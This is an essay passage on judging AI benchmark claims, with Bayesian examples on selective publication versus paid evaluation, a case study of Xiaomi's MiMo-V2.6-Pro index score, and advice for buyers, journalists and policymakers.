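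Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, ran the same open model through two hosts on 128 office tasks, and it scored 26.12 with one and 62.25 with the other. The first host accepted only four images per request, though some tasks needed 13. The other stopped the model at 32,768 tokens, despite advertising a limit eight times as high. A third host met all the requirements, but the researchers don't name it because its terms of service prohibit benchmarking. A company can therefore keep a result from the public even if it made neither the model nor the test.

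### Why selection matters more than payment

A simple calculation suggests that knowing how many results a lab didn't publish is usually more important than knowing whether it paid for the test, which readers often ask first.

Suppose that every model is either strong or ordinary, and that a reader starts out thinking both equally likely. On any one test, a strong model gets a flattering score with probability 0.8 and an ordinary one with probability 0.2. The tests are independent, so luck on one has no effect on the others. Bayes' rule gives the reader's new odds that the model is strong:

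new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if strong ÷ chance of the result if ordinary)

The odds that the model is strong start at 1 to 1. If Northmoor names one test in advance and then gets a flattering score on it, the odds become 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4 to 1, so the reader should be 80% sure that the model is strong.

If Northmoor runs ten tests and publishes only the best result, without mentioning the others, a strong model is almost certain to get at least one flattering score (1 − 0.2¹⁰ > 0.9999). But an ordinary model will also get one 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.893). The odds that the model is strong are then only 1.12 to 1, so the reader should be about 53% sure that it is. Although the published score is accurate and nobody paid for it, the reader has learned almost nothing from it.

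If Northmoor publishes all ten results and eight are flattering, each flattering result multiplies the odds by 4 and each of the other two divides them by 4. The odds are then 4⁸ ÷ 4² = 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1.

Payment does less damage in this example, even if it makes the evaluator very lenient. Suppose a paid evaluator doubles an ordinary model's chance of a flattering score from 0.2 to 0.4, and raises a strong model's chance to 0.9. That doubling is much larger than the effect found in the review of drug trials. A flattering score from this evaluator, on a test named in advance, still gives odds of 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25 to 1.

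| What the reader sees | Odds that the model is strong | Belief that it is strong |
|---|---|---|
| A flattering score on one test named in advance | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The same, from a lenient paid evaluator | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| The best of ten unnamed tests | 1.12 to 1 | 53% |
| All ten tests, eight of them flattering | 4,096 to 1 | 99.98% |

The paid evaluator would have to give undeservedly good results to about 80% of ordinary models before its result became as uninformative as the best of ten results. But a sponsor that pays for a report may also get a veto over its publication, so payment and selection often come together, as they did in the antidepressant trials. Readers therefore have good reason to ask who paid, even if the evaluator is honest.

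Real tests are not independent, which makes a full table weaker evidence. Two coding benchmarks may use the same harness or share leaked questions, so a model that gets lucky on one will tend to get lucky on the other. Suppose the ten tests form five pairs, and both tests in a pair always give the same result. The eight flattering scores then count as only four, and the two poor ones count as one, so the odds fall to 4⁴ ÷ 4, or 64 to 1, which is still a probability of about 98%.

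Correlation between tests also makes selection less harmful, because the lab has fewer separate chances to get lucky. If the ten tests form five pairs that always agree, the best of ten is only the best of five, and the reader can be 60% sure instead of 53%. If all ten tests always agreed, the reader would be 80% sure whether the lab published one result or all ten.

### Xiaomi's claim to lead the open models

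On 22 September 2026 Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, released an open-weight model called MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Xiaomi said the model scored 46.32 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Dotson, 2026, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*). In the comparison Xiaomi cited, two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored 45 and 44. The headline of *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026) called MiMo the top open-weight model in the world.

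Artificial Analysis ran the test, and its own page supports the claim. *MiMo-V2.6-Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives the model a score of 46 and ranks it first among 114 large open-weight models. There is no sign that Xiaomi paid for this. But the score was public within hours of the launch, so Artificial Analysis probably had early access, which benefits any evaluator.

Xiaomi owned none of the questions, but it could have studied many of them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists each test's weight in the index. In the September version, at least 45% of the score came from five tests with public questions, including Humanity's Last Exam and the coding test SciCode. Another 5% came from a private set of 657 office-automation tasks. Xiaomi's rivals could have trained on the public questions too, so the comparison isn't necessarily biased in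 Xiaomi's favour.

The settings were about as neutral as possible. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instructions, although it accepts a lab's recommendation on how much randomness to allow in the answers. Earlier in September it had moved its main coding test to a minimal harness that works with any model, according to a copy of its announcement kept by the newsletter The Code. Three AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grade some of the work, so no Xiaomi model graded its own answers.

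The tested model was also the one Xiaomi released, since anyone can download it. Customers who use it through another host may still get worse results, as Epoch's tests showed. Xiaomi also sells, at ten times the price, a version it says is equally good and up to 20 times faster, but the score of 46 doesn't cover that version.

Only Xiaomi knows how many versions it tried before choosing this one. Artificial Analysis ran three of the tests, worth 30% of the index, only once per task, so luck could have affected the results.

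The lead is small compared with the uncertainty. Artificial Analysis gives the score of 46 without a margin of error, but we can estimate one roughly from the number of tasks. Three of the ten tests have only 66, 70 and 100 tasks, and each counts for 10% of the index. If a model passes about 40% of the tasks in each, its scores would vary across equally fair choices of tasks, with standard deviations of about 6, 6 and 5 points. That is 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 points on the index, for a combined standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.6² + 0.5²), or about 1 point.

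GLM-5.3's 45 is probably a rounded figure, so MiMo's lead was somewhere between 0.8 and 1.8 points. If the two models' errors are independent, the lead has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the two models were equally likely to be better beforehand, a lead of 1.3 points would make it roughly 80% likely that MiMo is better on tasks like these. The lead is somewhat more certain than this because both models took the same tasks, but the other seven tests add uncertainty.

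The category Xiaomi chose excludes better models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the index, and MiMo trailed them by five times its lead over GLM-5.3. Xiaomi's other publicised scores, as Dotson reports them, compare MiMo with Claude Opus 5, which was two months old, rather than with Fable 5.1. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, MiMo scored 89.9 and Opus 5 scored 89.1, a gap equivalent to less than one of the test's 89 tasks. Artificial Analysis had already replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 in its index with a harder version.

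Xiaomi could not have stopped publication for long, because anyone can download MiMo and test it. A university group could also afford to check most of the score, though not the part that depends on private questions. MiMo generated 140 million tokens during the index, which would cost about $122 at Xiaomi's price, plus the cost of input and AI judges.

The date also matters because the index keeps changing. Artificial Analysis released four versions in September alone. Version 4.3.2, which gave the model its score of 46, lasted only until October. By mid-November the model had a score of 30 on the new version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Xiaomi*. The score of the previous model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, also fell. It tied for first among open-weight models in April with 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), but has only 26 in a later comparison,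 Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B*. Comparing the April score with September's would make Xiaomi's models appear to be getting worse.

One of the ten tests, a set of physics problems worth 10% of the index, was labeled "Under review" on MiMo's page. The test's developers later corrected errors in the problems, and Artificial Analysis switched to the revised set in October.

Xiaomi's claim was therefore accurate at the time. It is good evidence that MiMo was among the best open-weight models in September, but much weaker evidence that MiMo was better than GLM-5.3.

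### When a sponsored result deserves real weight

A result that is bad for the sponsor deserves more weight than the same result from a neutral tester. The lenient evaluator in the example gives an unflattering score to only 10% of strong models and 60% of ordinary ones. Its unflattering scores give odds of 6 to 1 that the model is ordinary, compared with 4 to 1 from a neutral test. The 2% score that Epoch published for Grok 4, after xAI had paid for the test, is convincing for this reason. The argument is weaker if the lab has something to gain from the bad score, such as an excuse to delay a product.

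A flattering sponsored result also deserves real weight if the evaluator kept a holdout set and the model did as well on it as on the other questions. A full table of tests that the evaluator chose in advance is nearly as good, because it leaves little room to select flattering results. Naming the test early takes little work. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on Australian medical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds. Epstein kept 112 of the 142 questions private and, before running any model, wrote down the one thing he wanted to find out, which was whether the best model scored clearly above or below 90%.

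Epstein raised this threshold to 95% after seeing results, which advance commitments are meant to prevent. But he disclosed the change, so readers can check whether it mattered. The best model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, scored 92.7%, with a margin of error from 87.1% to 96.0%. The old and new thresholds both fall inside that range, so the test is inconclusive either way. Epstein also declines to rank the five highest scorers in his main group, whose scores range from 82.2% to 92.7%, because their margins overlap. His answer keys still need independent review, but a lab could ask an evaluator it pays to follow the same steps.

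Readers who respond to these problems by ignoring all sponsored results lose useful evidence. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, treats trusting evaluations and ignoring them as two equally obvious ways to fail. In the example above, a reader who ignores the lenient evaluator stays at 50% when the evidence supports 69%. A reader who dismissed FrontierMath in January 2025 because OpenAI had paid for it would have missed much of the best evidence of how fast AI was improving at mathematics, including scores on problems whose answers OpenAI had not received. Dismissing every sponsored result would also remove a lab's reason to accept strict terms, because readers would trust a result with a holdout set and a free hand for the evaluator no more than a press release.

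### Advice for buyers, journalists and policymakers

Buyers need to know whether a model can do their work at a reasonable price, so a one-point lead on a public index should hardly affect their choice. They can use published scores to draw up a shortlist, then test the candidates on their own tasks with the host and software they plan to use. They should choose the tasks before seeing any answers. A test of fifty tasks will reliably detect only large differences, perhaps 15 to 20 points, but smaller ones may not matter much.

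Stenstrom and colleagues, whose employer sells AI to businesses, found that four of their seven groups of office tasks no longer separated the leading systems. Nearly all the differences came from database work and from combining data across spreadsheet tabs. If a buyer doesn't need either, price and speed may be better reasons to choose a model. Buyers should also count failed and empty replies as wrong answers, because leaving them out changed the study's ranking.

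Journalists have to write about a score before anyone can reproduce it, but they can still state who ran the test, with which version of the benchmark and harness, and how big the lead is in tasks as well as points. "About level with GLM-5.3" would have been a fairer description of MiMo than a claim that it was the world's best. Unlike most readers, journalists can also ask the lab which other tests it ran and whether the evaluator could have published a bad result. A refusal to answer is worth reporting. If a score changes later, the correction should appear in the original article, because that is the one people will find.

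Policymakers have to be most suspicious of reassuring results, which in a test for dangerous abilities are low scores. If a dangerous model looks safe in 20% of possible set-ups, a lab that tries ten and reports the most reassuring result can make the model look safe 89% of the time. Regulators, unlike individual readers, can prevent this by requiring labs to list every safety test before they run it and to report all the results.

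Policymakers also hear from labs that have a stake in the rules. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that evaluations now serve at once as marketing, governance tools and evidence for or against regulation. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what the claim is, what the benchmark tested, and what evidence connects the two. A high score on a medical exam, for instance, doesn't establish that a model is safe to use with patients.

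Better evidence also depends on outside evaluators' access to AI models, which governments can influence. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define "appropriate". Governments are also large buyers, and Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing law, including the rules on public purchasing, already gives American agencies the authority to evaluate AI systems continuously instead of relying on a single benchmark.

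Legislators should avoid writing a commercial index into law. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score fell from 46 to 30 in about two months because Artificial Analysis changed its tests. A rule for models that scored above 40 would have applied to it in September but not in November.
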